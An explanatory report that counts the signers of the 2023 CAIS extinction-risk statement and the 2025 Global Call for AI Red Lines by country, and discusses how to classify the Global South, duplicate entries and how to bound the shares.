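# Where the signers of international AI risk statements and red lines calls come from

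## What are these statements, and how can their signers be counted by country?

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives, former politicians and other public figures have signed a series of short statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some only warn, such as the well-known one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023. Others ask governments to agree on international limits, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines (the Global Call) of September 2025. Both are brief and offer little argument, so much of any influence they have comes from their signers, and it is reasonable to ask where those people come from.

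### What the signers put their names to

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction-risk statement on 30 May 2023. It consists of a single claim, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no treaty proposal or deadline and names no government. On the page that hosts the text, *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS says it aims to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, which makes the list of names central to the statement's purpose.

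The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes Bill Gates and the musician Grimes. Anyone can fill in the web form, and CAIS has no written criteria for inclusion. CAIS reported in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had verified signers by email confirmation or personal contact. This check establishes that a person exists and signed, but not their nationality or country of residence, which the form's output does not record.

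The Global Call is longer and more demanding. Three organisations launched it on 22 September 2025, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They had 20 partner organisations, according to their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting that morning.

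The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back it with robust enforcement. A red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that people judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers give examples, such as keeping AI systems away from nuclear launch authority or forbidding systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but signers don't commit to any of these. The organisers leave the list to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

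The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a written criterion for signers. The organisers invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission before publishing it. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch. The organisers may have applied the criterion less strictly since then, as the later part of the *Individual Signatories* list includes high-school students, a parish priest and an excavator operator who used to write for the *Journal de Montréal*. The campaign has several lists, one inside another: a featured list with portraits, a longer list of initial signers, and a list of everyone who has signed since. A country's percentage of signers therefore means little unless the reader knows which list it describes.

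Where signers come from matters because the Global Call addresses every government. Its organisers propose a General Assembly resolution as one route, and developing countries hold most of the votes there. A government in Nairobi or Dhaka deciding whether to accept and enforce such limits may well want to know whether anyone from its region helped ask for them. The 2023 statement requests nothing so specific, but "global priority" is still a claim about what everyone should care about.

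### Which countries go in which group

Neither CAIS nor the organisers of the Global Call publish a count by country alongside the signers' names, so anyone who wants one has to sort the signers into groups before counting them.

The starting point is the classification of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In UNCTAD's *Country classification* the developing economies are broadly Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. That grouping is too coarse for the present question, because it puts China, Singapore, Qatar and Malawi together. Two adjustments make it usable:

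- China gets a line of its own. The charge that these statements are a Western and Chinese project is untestable if Chinese signers count towards the Global South.
- Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Gulf states, Türkiye and the Caucasus form a borderline group, also with its own line, because definitions of the Global South disagree about them.

The Global South means the remaining developing economies on UNCTAD's list. The West means the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe except Russia. Japan, South Korea, Israel and Russia are in neither group, and each has its own line.

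In *Development and Globalization* (2016), UNCTAD conceded that the UN system has no established convention for the words "developed" and "developing". UN statisticians now treat a country's category as its own sovereign decision. In 2016 UNCTAD named only Israel and Japan as developed economies in Asia, and it kept Georgia and the Commonwealth of Independent States in a third category, "transition economies". South Korea has since moved to the developed group, and the third category no longer exists, which is why the Caucasus is awkward to classify. Under the 2016 classification, Alice Oh, Jinwoo Shin and Dae-Shik Kim, three professors at the South Korean university KAIST who signed the extinction-risk statement, would presumably have counted as signers from a developing economy.

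Two other definitions of "Global South" are in common use. One is membership of the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc in which more than 130 developing countries negotiate at the UN. The other is based on income, with some writers counting every economy below the World Bank's high-income group. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person and revises the list every 1 July (World Bank, *Understanding country income*, 2025). The table lists the countries whose classification depends on which definition is used.

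| Place | Group in these counts | Member of the G77? | World Bank income group, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Gulf states | Borderline | Yes | High |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong | Borderline | No | High |
| Türkiye, Georgia | Borderline | No | Upper-middle |
| Mexico | Global South | No (left after joining the OECD) | Upper-middle |
| Chile | Global South | Yes | High |
| Ukraine | The West | No | Upper-middle |
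| China | Own line | Acts with it, as "the Group of 77 and China" | Upper-middle |

These differences change how some signers are counted. Under the G77 test, a professor at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico who signed the Global Call does not count as Global South. Under the income test, neither does an associate professor at the Universidad de Concepción in Chile who signed the extinction-risk statement. The income test does include the chief innovation officer of the Ukrainian Catholic University, who signed the Global Call and whom hardly anyone would describe as a voice from the Global South. Türkiye probably matters most in practice, since the open list of the Global Call has a cluster of signers from Istanbul universities and Turkish firms. Under the income test, a country near a threshold can also be reclassified in July, which changes the count even if no signer has moved.

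Using UNCTAD's geography and listing borderline countries on a separate line seems the least bad choice. Readers who think Türkiye or Singapore belongs in the Global South can add that line to the Global South count.

### Two ways to place a person

An affiliation count places each signer in the country of the institution listed beside their name. An origin count places each signer in the country of their nationality or public career, where someone has documented it. The two counts match for many entries but can differ sharply for others, as four real entries show.

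| Signer | Entry on the list | Affiliation count | Origin count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ressa | Global Call: Columbia University; Rappler | United States (the West), doubtful | Philippines (Global South) |
| Juan Manuel Santos | Global Call: former President of Colombia; chair of The Elders | United Kingdom (the West) | Colombia (Global South) |
| Audrey Tang | Global Call: Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador and first digital minister; University of Oxford | Taiwan (borderline), doubtful | Taiwan (borderline) |
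| Foutse Khomh | Extinction-risk statement: Polytechnique Montréal | Canada (the West) | Doubtful |

Ressa's entry lists two institutions, Columbia in New York and Rappler, the news site she runs in Manila. The simplest rule for an affiliation count is to use the first institution and flag the entry as doubtful if another would put the signer in a different group. Under this rule, Ressa is an American signer flagged as doubtful, which is a strange result for someone who has spent decades reporting from Southeast Asia. The origin count gives a more sensible answer, but it has to rely on her public career because she holds both Philippine and US citizenship.

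Santos, a former president of Colombia, is an even stranger case. His current affiliation is The Elders, a group of former leaders with its office in London, so a strict affiliation count lists him under the UK. Counting former offices as affiliations would place him under Colombia, but the same rule would have to apply to every former minister who now teaches at an American university. The count would then go by origin for politicians and by affiliation for everyone else.

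Tang signed both statements. The 2023 entry lists only Taiwanese posts, while the 2025 entry also lists Oxford. Taiwan still comes first because a current public office counts as an institution. Tang could be counted in either the borderline group or the West, but the choice doesn't change the figure for the Global South.

Khomh is a software engineering professor who earned his first degrees in Cameroon and then a doctorate in Montréal. He is counted under Canada by affiliation because he works there. His classification by origin is uncertain, since where a person studied is only a hint about nationality and his public career has been Canadian.

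The affiliation count can also err in the other direction. Jason Hickey signed the extinction-risk statement as head of Google's research office in Accra, so an affiliation count can place him in Ghana, though his earlier career was at the California Institute of Technology.

Counting signers by affiliation shows which institutions lent their support and, roughly, how far the organisers' contacts reached. Counting them by origin comes closer to what most people mean when they ask whether the Global South had a voice, but origins are often hard to find. Ressa and Santos have encyclopaedia biographies, while most of the lecturers and engineers further down the lists have no published record of their nationality. Guessing from surnames would be worse than leaving the question open. Fernandez, for example, is the surname of both a Microsoft researcher on the 2023 list and a priest in Cebu, in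 the Philippines, on the 2025 one. An affiliation count is therefore the only workable method for a full list, and an origin count makes sense for featured lists and other small sets of well-known people. Figures from the two methods shouldn't be compared with each other.

### What goes wrong in the lists themselves

The lists are web pages that people built for display, and they are messy as data.

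Some names appear twice on the open list of the Global Call. Zhimin Zhao of Queen's University has two consecutive entries, one as a doctoral student and one as a researcher, and the lawyer Christian Caracas appears under two slightly different versions of his name. The Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication has two entries among the organisations. Because only about 90 organisations are listed, the duplicate raises the apparent share of the Global South by roughly a percentage point.

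Other entries lack an institution. Lillian Ratliff signed the extinction-risk statement as "Associate Professor", with no university, and Huigang Liang's entry has three titles and no employer. A quick search is enough to place signers like these two, who both teach in the United States. It won't place someone who gave only a first name and a trade, as several signers on the open list of the Global Call did. These entries have to stay in the total as doubtful cases, because dropping them would mean assuming that their signers are spread across countries in the same proportions as everyone else.

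Multinational employers are a more serious problem, since both lists contain many employees of Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. "Software Engineer, Google" could mean California, London, São Paulo or Bangalore. A workable rule is to use the employer's headquarters unless the entry names a place. Hickey's entry names Accra. The entry for Marcelo Camara, at Microsoft, gives only "LatAm", which identifies the regional group but not the country. Most of the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the regional shares, because a signer placed in California instead of London is still counted in the West. But the rule will count some engineers who work in India or Brazil as Western, which lowers the Global South's share. The alternative, treating every Google employee's location as doubtful, would make the upper bound too high to be useful.

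The count also depends on the date of the copy used. An archived version of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), saved the day after launch, has fewer names than a copy from October 2024. CAIS inserted some of the later names among the earlier ones. Shrisha Rao of IIIT-Bangalore, for instance, appears in the middle of the 2024 list, between two names that were adjacent in the earlier version. A copy of the page from January 2026 shows only 50 people: the first 49 on the 2024 list plus Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS. The next person on the 2024 list is Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal and the most senior South Asian politician to sign, so a count based on the 2026 copy would miss him and several hundred others.

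Affiliations also go out of date. A list shows the job a person had when they signed, or when somebody last edited the entry, so one statement lists Daniel Kokotajlo as working at OpenAI and the other as having left. Many such moves don't affect country counts because they stay within one country, but some cross borders, as Tang's case shows.

### Shares, bounds and why a margin of error would mislead

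Once the duplicates are out, let $N$ be the number of distinct signers, $G$ the number who clearly belong to the Global South, and $D$ the number of doubtful cases who might. The share then lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{G}{N} \;\le\; \text{share of the Global South} \;\le\; \frac{G + D}{N}$$

The lower bound counts every doubtful case as outside the Global South, and the upper bound counts them all as inside. The true figure should be between the two, usually not close to either, because the doubtful cases are seldom all inside or all outside. The borderline group is not part of $D$, because its members' countries are known and the disagreement is only about how to classify those countries.

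If the four people above were the whole list ($N = 4$), the affiliation count would have nobody clearly from the Global South and one doubtful case, Ressa, so the share would be between 0% and 25%. The origin count would include Ressa and Santos, with Khomh doubtful and Tang borderline, which gives 50% to 75%. The two ranges don't overlap. These four are hard cases, and they would affect the share much less on a full list, which has hundreds of people whose placement nobody would dispute. But featured lists are short and full of former presidents and laureates with several posts, so the choice of rule can matter a great deal there.

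The bounds are tighter on a longer list. If 600 people have signed, and 40 are clearly from the Global South and 15 more might be, their share is between 6.7% and 9.2%.

It would be a mistake to give such a figure the kind of confidence interval pollsters use. The usual formula gives plus or minus 2 points for 40 in 600 (about 6.7%), but that interval describes how far the share in a random sample is likely to stray from the share in the population it was drawn from. Signers are volunteers who heard about the statement, or were contacted by an organiser, and chose to add their names. They are not a random sample of the world's AI researchers or of any other population, and nobody knows what chance a given researcher had of ending up on the list.

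The share has no sampling error as a description of the list, where the only uncertainty comes from doubtful cases and coding mistakes. Its error could be far larger than 2 points if it is used to estimate what experts around the world believe, and the formula doesn't measure that error. If the organisers gathered another 600 names through the same contacts, with the same mix of countries, the interval would shrink to about 1.4 points, but the list would be no more representative.

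For the same reason, a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement. CAIS noted one absence in its press release, that of Meta's leaders, but there would be no record of a professor in Lagos who didn't sign because they never received the email.

### Why the number of countries says little

Organisers who do report on geography often give the number of countries. The Global Call's organisers describe one of their workshops, held in London, as a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries. Readers can learn very little from such a number about the share of people from each country.

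A statement from another field is a good test because its organiser published the names of the countries. In October 2023, Elon University, in North Carolina, released a set of principles for AI in universities at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. According to Elon's *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, more than 140 organisations, administrators and scholars from 48 countries collaborated on them. Elon lists the countries, from Afghanistan to Wales, but does not give the number of signers from any of them.

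The first problem is that the list counts England, Scotland and Wales separately. Counting them together as the United Kingdom reduces the total from 48 countries to 46. Under the grouping above, 21 of the 46 belong to the Global South, 20 to the West and two to the borderline group (Georgia and Singapore). The other three are China, Japan and Israel. The Global South therefore makes up 46% of the countries, slightly more than the West.

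If there are 140 signers with one country each, the published list of countries is compatible with a Global South share anywhere from 15% to 82%. Every country on the list must have at least one signer. If each of the 21 Global South countries has exactly one, the Global South's share is 21 out of 140, or 15%. If instead each of the 25 other countries has exactly one, the remaining 115 signers come from the Global South, and its share is 82%.

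The low end is perhaps more plausible, because an American university coordinated the statement and several of the academic groups whose leaders signed are American, but this is a guess about recruitment that the country list can't confirm. One signer from Saint Lucia adds as much to the number of countries as all the signers from the United States combined. An organiser can therefore do much to make a statement look global by recruiting one colleague in each of twenty countries, though the same number can also come about by accident.

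## Where did the signers of the 2023 extinction-risk statement come from?

About nine in ten signers worked at Western institutions, around 4% at institutions in the Global South, and a little over 1% at institutions in China. These figures come from a hand count by affiliation, since nobody seems to have published a tally by country.

The fullest available list of signers is a copy of the Center for AI Safety page from 4 October 2024. It has 689 names and no duplicates. The page ends with a "Show More" button, so the copy may be missing some names.

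| Group | Signers | Share of 689 | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The West** | **625** | **90.7%** | |
| United States | 348 | 50.5% | |
| United Kingdom | 128 | 18.6% | |
| Rest of Europe | 101 | 14.7% | Germany 19, Spain 12, France 8, Italy 8, Sweden 8, elsewhere 46 |
| Canada | 40 | 5.8% | |
| Australia and New Zealand | 8 | 1.2% | |
| **Global South** | **26** | **3.8%** | |
| Latin America | 11 | 1.6% | Brazil 6, Colombia 2, Chile 1, Mexico 1, country not given 1 |
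| Africa | 6 | 0.9% | South Africa 4, Ghana 1, Uganda 1 |
| South Asia | 6 | 0.9% | India 3, Bangladesh 1, Nepal 1, Pakistan 1 |
| South-East Asia | 3 | 0.4% | Philippines 2, Vietnam 1 |
| **China** | **9** | **1.3%** | |
| **Borderline group** | **7** | **1.0%** | Hong Kong 3, Taiwan 2, Singapore 1, Georgia 1 |
| **Japan, South Korea, Israel, Russia** | **20** | **2.9%** | Japan 8, South Korea 6, Israel 3, Russia 3 |
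| **Not placed** | **2** | **0.3%** | |

The totals for each group are more reliable than the figures for countries within the West. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so all 63 of its employees on the list count as British, though many probably work in California.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together supplied 105 signers, about four times as many as the 26 from Africa, Latin America, South Asia and South-East Asia combined. OpenAI alone supplied 29.

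The 26 signers come from at least 13 countries, and half worked in Brazil, South Africa or India. Nobody on the list worked at an institution in Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt or Argentina.

### How firm is the 4% figure?

Five doubtful cases could raise the Global South's share:

- Karim Beguir runs InstaDeep, an AI company that started in Tunis and now has its head office in London.
- Thuan Pham gave his former job at Uber first and his seat on the board of Nubank, a Brazilian bank, second.
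- Hussain Nadim gave only the name of a fellowship, which belongs to Yale.
- Sanjiv Rai gave a company, Genic AI, without saying where it is.
- Dave Livingston gave the title of professor emeritus but no university.

The count puts the first three in the West and leaves the last two unplaced. If all five belonged to the Global South, its total would be 31:

$$\frac{26}{689} = 3.8\% \;\le\; \text{share of the Global South} \;\le\; \frac{31}{689} = 4.5\%$$

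Stricter rules could also lower the total. Jason Hickey of Google and Marcelo Camara of Microsoft are in the Global South total only because their entries name a place there. Eugenio Vargas Garcia was a Brazilian diplomat posted to the consulate in San Francisco. Removing these three from the original 26 leaves 23, or 3.3%. Adding the whole borderline group to the 26 instead gives 33, or 4.8%. Under any reasonable rules, the affiliation count stays well below 10%.

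The Chinese figure is small enough for individual cases to matter more. Six of the nine worked for organisations that are plainly on the mainland, including two professors at Tsinghua University and Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The other three worked for companies:

- Alvin Wang Graylin was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese firm.
- Hongwei Qin was a research director at SenseTime, which has offices in Hong Kong and on the mainland.
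- Hongyi Zhang was a research scientist at ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing but employs researchers abroad.

China's share is therefore somewhere between 0.9% and 1.3%.

### What changed after the first day

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page listed 376 names on 31 May 2023, the day after the launch. By October 2024, CAIS had added 314 people and removed one, Des Browne, a member of the House of Lords. The next table compares the two full lists with two shorter versions, discussed below.

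| Group | Full list, 31 May 2023 | Full list, 4 October 2024 | Names shown before "Show More", 2024 | Featured list, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The West | 337 (89.6%) | 625 (90.7%) | 175 (92.1%) | 43 (86%) |
| Global South | 17 (4.5%) | 26 (3.8%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| China | 4 (1.1%) | 9 (1.3%) | 7 (3.7%) | 5 (10%) |
| Borderline group | 5 (1.3%) | 7 (1.0%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Japan, South Korea, Israel, Russia | 12 (3.2%) | 20 (2.9%) | 6 (3.2%) | 1 (2%) |
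| Not placed | 1 (0.3%) | 2 (0.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 376 | 689 | 190 | 50 |

The list nearly doubled in length, but the share of signers working in the Global South fell from 4.5% to 3.8%. Only nine of the 314 new signers worked there, and about 14 would have kept the share steady. Over the same period, the number of signers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rose by a combined 50. The drop in the Global South's share is small, and it would almost disappear if all five doubtful cases belonged to the Global South.

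The occupations of signers from the Global South changed more than their share of all signers. All 17 Global South signers on the first list were academics: four in Brazil, three in South Africa, two in the Philippines and one each in Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, India, Mexico, Pakistan, Uganda and Vietnam. Only three of the nine who signed later were academics, including Tulio de Oliveira, a bioinformatics professor at Stellenbosch University in South Africa.

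The other six later signers had more varied jobs. Two came from government: Vargas Garcia and Nepal's former prime minister Baburam Bhattarai. Alakh Pandey founded Physics Wallah, an Indian education company, and Andre Fernando De Almeida founded Dom Rock, a Brazilian technology firm. The remaining two were Hickey and Camara.

The number of signers from China rose from four to nine. The additions were the three company employees and two academics, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University. No one on the launch list was from a Chinese technology company. One researcher each from SenseTime and ByteDance signed later, but neither company's leaders did, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.

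### Who appears at the top

The January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety page shows 50 people, and most visitors will not read the full list of 689. None of the 50 worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia. Bhattarai would have been the next person shown. Five of the 50 worked in China, a share about eight times as large as on the full list. The West's share is 86%, slightly lower than on the full list because China's is larger.

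An absence from 50 places is weak evidence of anything by itself. If CAIS had put the 689 names in random order, the first 50 would have included 1.9 people from the Global South on average, and the chance of including none would have been

$$\binom{663}{50} \Big/ \binom{689}{50} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven.

A longer extract makes chance a much less plausible explanation. A 2024 printout of the Center for AI Safety page shows the 190 names that visitors saw before they pressed "Show More". Bhattarai is the only one of the 190 from a Global South institution. If the order were random, about seven would be, and the chance of seeing one or none would be roughly 0.2%. Seven of the nine Chinese signers were among the 190.

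CAIS put famous people and the heads of AI companies first, and 22 of the 50 people on the featured list worked for companies. Much of the rest of the page groups people by field or employer. Global South signers are mostly near the end. On the May 2023 list, the first of them, Norman Swazo of North South University in Bangladesh, is in 224th place, and people from the Global South make up 11% of the names from there on. Ordering the names by fame could produce this pattern even if nobody considered geography. Still, a reader who looks only at the top of the page will see a larger share of Chinese signers and a smaller share from the Global South than in the full list.

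The launch publicity had the same slant. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signers in its press release. The next day's list has three academics at Chinese institutions, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and 17 in the Global South. The release doesn't mention the 17 as a group or by name, though some of them may have signed after CAIS wrote it. CAIS probably had a good reason to draw attention to the Chinese names, since critics could answer a warning from American researchers alone by saying that China will carry on regardless.

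The few Chinese signatures may have had a disproportionate effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argues that senior Chinese figures who appeared in forums and publications abroad helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Its two examples are the extinction-risk statement and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is hard to tell how much the statement itself contributed. No comparable claim seems to exist for the signers in Brazil or South Africa.

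Journalists paid more attention to companies and famous researchers than to countries. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Meta, its then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the AI critic Gary Marcus were missing from the list of signers. Two Meta employees had signed by October 2024, but LeCun and Marcus had not.

### What the signers do for a living

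Most of the Global South signers are academics, while a third of the Western signers work for companies. The table sorts signers by the first job they gave and uses CAIS's label to separate AI scientists from other academics.

| Role | Global South (26) | The West (625) |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientist at a university or research institute | 8 (31%) | 138 (22%) |
| Other academic | 12 (46%) | 207 (33%) |
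| Company executive, founder or employee | 4 (15%) | 201 (32%) |
| Current or former official or politician | 2 (8%) | 11 (2%) |
| Non-profit, media, arts and other | 0 | 68 (11%) |

A few Western signers could go in a different row, because they combine jobs or run organisations that are hard to classify, but moving them wouldn't change the pattern. The label "AI scientist" is less reliable, because signers chose it themselves by ticking a box on CAIS's web form. For example, James Mickens, a professor of computer science at Harvard, is listed among the "Other Notable Figures", while a professor at Zagreb's faculty of economics and business is listed among the AI scientists.

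AI scientists make up 40% of the academic signers from both the Global South (8 of 20) and the West (138 of 345), so the table doesn't show that the Global South's signers were more expert as a group. The other twelve academics from the Global South include a haematologist in Cape Town, a professor of art in Pretoria and a psychologist at Pakistan's Institute of Business Management. The Western academics are just as mixed and include many physicists and philosophers.

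The difference is larger outside universities. The Global South makes up 5.1% of the 392 academics on the list but only 1.9% of the 211 people from companies. Its overall share is low partly because many people signed from a few AI companies, all with headquarters in the United States or Britain. The share would still be low without the companies, because the Global South has few academics on the list and no signers from think tanks, charities or news organisations. The West has 68 signers from such organisations, many of which work on AI risk or fund that work.

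### Would an origin count look different?

Counting signers by origin instead of affiliation would almost certainly raise the Global South total, but the size of the increase is unknown. The job titles on the list support only one clear addition. Luis Videgaray, a former foreign minister of Mexico, counts as American by affiliation because he taught at MIT when he signed. Counting by origin adds him to the Global South but removes Hickey, whose earlier career was in the United States, so the total stays at 26.

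Using biographies would bring in more people, but also more disagreement about where to place them. James Manyika, a Zimbabwean-American senior vice president at Google, is on the featured list. His nationality would support counting him under Zimbabwe, but his public career has been largely American. If he is counted under Zimbabwe, the featured list has one person from the Global South instead of none.

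The Global South share could be higher than the count shows, because some signers' origins are undocumented. By a rough calculation, it would reach 10% if 43 of the 625 people at Western institutions, or about one in fifteen, were originally from the Global South. That seems quite possible, given how many computer scientists in North America came from India, Iran or Latin America. Reaching 25% would take 147 people, nearly one in four, which seems less plausible given how many names on the list are British or European.

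Such a result would give some evidence of who moves to Toronto or California to do research, but it wouldn't add any signatures from universities in Lagos or Jakarta.

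## Where do the signers of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines come from?

Just over three-quarters of the people who signed the Global Call work at Western institutions, about 7% at institutions in the Global South and just under 2% at institutions in China. The Global South's share is nearly double its 3.8% share among signers of the extinction-risk statement. It varies considerably across parts of the campaign and is highest among the organisations that signed, at 16%. These figures again come from a hand count under the same rules.

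### How the totals grew

The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched on 22 September 2025 with 200-odd people and 70 organisations as signers. Its organisers said the people included 9 former heads of state or ministers and 10 Nobel laureates. By the time the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council that week, 11 laureates had signed, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was one of the campaign's two lead organisers.

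According to its home page, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had more than 300 "prominent figures", more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers among its signers by 30 July 2026. These seem to be the latest totals. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a follow-up appeal of 24 September 2026 about AI systems that improve themselves, involved two of the same organisers but gave no new figure for the Global Call.

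The home page also gives a figure of 15 "Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients". This isn't comparable with the 10 or 11 laureates of the previous autumn because it includes winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The featured list has exactly 15 recipients if the count includes three people who shared in a Nobel Peace Prize through an organisation: a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog and two climate scientists from the UN's climate panel.

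The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists 744 signers, far more than the 300 prominent people its organisers cite. The home page shows 65 people with portraits. A copy of the signatory page from 13 May 2026 has another 227 under "Initial Signatories" and 454 entries under "All Signatories". Two people appear twice in the "All Signatories" list, so it adds 452 people. The organisers' figure can't include most of this open list, and is probably the first two groups, which total 292, plus a few others.

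The "initial" label is also somewhat imprecise. "More than 200" would be a low description if 292 people had signed by launch day, so the organisers may have added some of them afterwards. The home page counter gives the number of organisations as "90+", but the page has 101 entries, or 100 without the second entry for the Bangladeshi radio network.

### The four lists side by side

The table places people by affiliation and organisations by their headquarters.

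| Group | Featured people, 30 July 2026 | Other initial signers, 13 May 2026 | Open list, 13 May 2026 | Organisations, 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The West | 55 (84.6%) | 198 (87.2%) | 323 (71.5%) | 68 (68%) |
| **Global South** | **4 (6.2%)** | **11 (4.8%)** | **36 (8.0%)** | **16 (16%)** |
| China | 4 (6.2%) | 5 (2.2%) | 4 (0.9%) | 4 (4%) |
| Borderline group | 1 (1.5%) | 6 (2.6%) | 24 (5.3%) | 3 (3%) |
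| Japan, South Korea, Israel, Russia | 1 (1.5%) | 4 (1.8%) | 7 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Not placed | 0 | 3 (1.3%) | 58 (12.8%) | 9 (9%) |
| Total | 65 | 227 | 452 | 100 |
| *Global South, upper bound* | *6 (9.2%)* | *15 (6.6%)* | *94 (20.8%)* | *25 (25%)* |
| *Global South, origin count* | *7 (10.8%)* | *not possible* | *not possible* | *not applicable* |

There is little doubt about where the signers on the first two lists come from. Among the initial signers, the doubtful cases are the two leaders of AI Safety Asia, an organization whose name gives a continent but no country; Daniel Ordaz, who runs the company Sendos; and Jimena Sofía Viveros Alvarez, who listed UNESCO first and her own firm second.

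Signers of the open list are much harder to place. The 58 unplaced signers include freelancers, a parish priest who gave only "Catholic Church" as his employer, and the founders of several tiny firms that could be anywhere. The upper bound of 20.8% is far too high to be realistic. Two of the 36 people counted in the lower bound are weak cases: a regional manager at what appears to be a Vietnamese furniture company, and the creator of a Brazilian YouTube channel who may work abroad. Without them, the lower bound is 7.5%.

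For the 744 people together, the bounds are

$$\frac{51}{744} = 6.9\% \;\le\; \text{share of the Global South} \;\le\; \frac{51 + 64}{744} = 15.5\%$$

The true share is probably much nearer the lower bound than the upper. If the 61 people whose country is unknown are distributed like the other signers, it is about 7.5%. Even the lower bound is above 4.5%, the highest plausible figure for the extinction-risk statement, so the Call's share is higher however the doubtful names are counted.

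The borderline group matters more than it did in 2023. It has 31 people across the three lists, half of them in Türkiye. Counting all 31 as part of the Global South would bring its total to 82 people, or 11%.

### The people on the home page

Four of the 65 featured people have posts in the Global South:

- Gustavo Béliz, a former minister in Argentina who chairs the country's Economic and Social Council, according to his entry.
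- Gbenga Sesan, who runs Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights group with its head office in Lagos.
- Adetola Salau, a special adviser to Nigeria's minister of education.
- Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa.

The origin count adds three more: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru. The affiliation rule counts Santos as British because of The Elders. Sagasti's only current post on the list is a UNESCO chair, and UNESCO has its headquarters in Paris, so the affiliation rule counts him as French. Sagasti and Ressa are the two doubtful cases behind the upper bound of 9.2%.

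The better figure for this list is seven of 65, or 10.8%. The home page lists these people because of who they are, and few readers would think of Santos as a British signer. Adams is perhaps the least certain of the seven, since she is counted for her South African career and not a documented nationality. Without her, the share would be 9.2%.

Counting by origin makes little difference to the other groups. The Chinese group keeps the same four people. The borderline group grows from one person to two with the addition of Ahmet Üzümcü, the Turkish diplomat who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It does not include Daron Acemoğlu, the Istanbul-born economist, because he has spent his public career in the United States. The West drops from 55 people to 51.

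The Global Call's home page shows Santos second, Ressa third and Sagasti sixth, whereas none of the 50 people shown on the extinction-risk page in January 2026 worked in the Global South. A visitor who looks only at the first row or two of portraits will therefore think the Global Call is more global than its full list of signers supports.

African signers are less visible. None of the 18 signers the organisers named in their launch release is from Africa, and two, Santos and Ressa, are from the Global South. The organisers' home page prints statements from eight people. Ressa is the only one from the Global South, and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the only one from China.

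Former leaders account for much of the Global South's presence among the featured signers. Ten featured signers list a past office as head of state, head of government or minister, and three of them are Latin American (Santos, Sagasti and Béliz). Of the four who led a country, two are from Latin America (Santos and Sagasti) and two are from Europe (Mary Robinson of Ireland and Enrico Letta of Italy).

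If the call had mentioned extinction, its list of signers might well have been more Western. Some readers of the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, were disappointed that it didn't. Segerie replied that the team chose to leave the word out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The Global South's share of signers is highest in those two groups, at 3 of 10 former leaders and 16 of 100 organisations. The effect on the list is only an inference, and nobody has published the names of people who would have refused to sign a stronger text.

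### The other initial signers

The Global South's share is lowest among the 227 other initial signers, at 4.8% (11 people), only about one percentage point higher than on the extinction-risk statement. The 11 work in eight countries: two each in Nigeria, Brazil and India, and one each in Tanzania, Kenya, Senegal, Indonesia and the Philippines. They include a judge on Senegal's supreme court and the director of science and technology at the education ministry of Lagos State.

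AI companies partly explain the Global South's small share, as they did in 2023. Of these 227 signers, 38 work at Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, more than three times as many as come from the whole Global South. But without those 38, the Global South's share would still be only 5.8%. Most of the others are professors at European and North American universities or staff of Western non-profits, many of which work on AI safety. About two in five of the 227 work in the United States.

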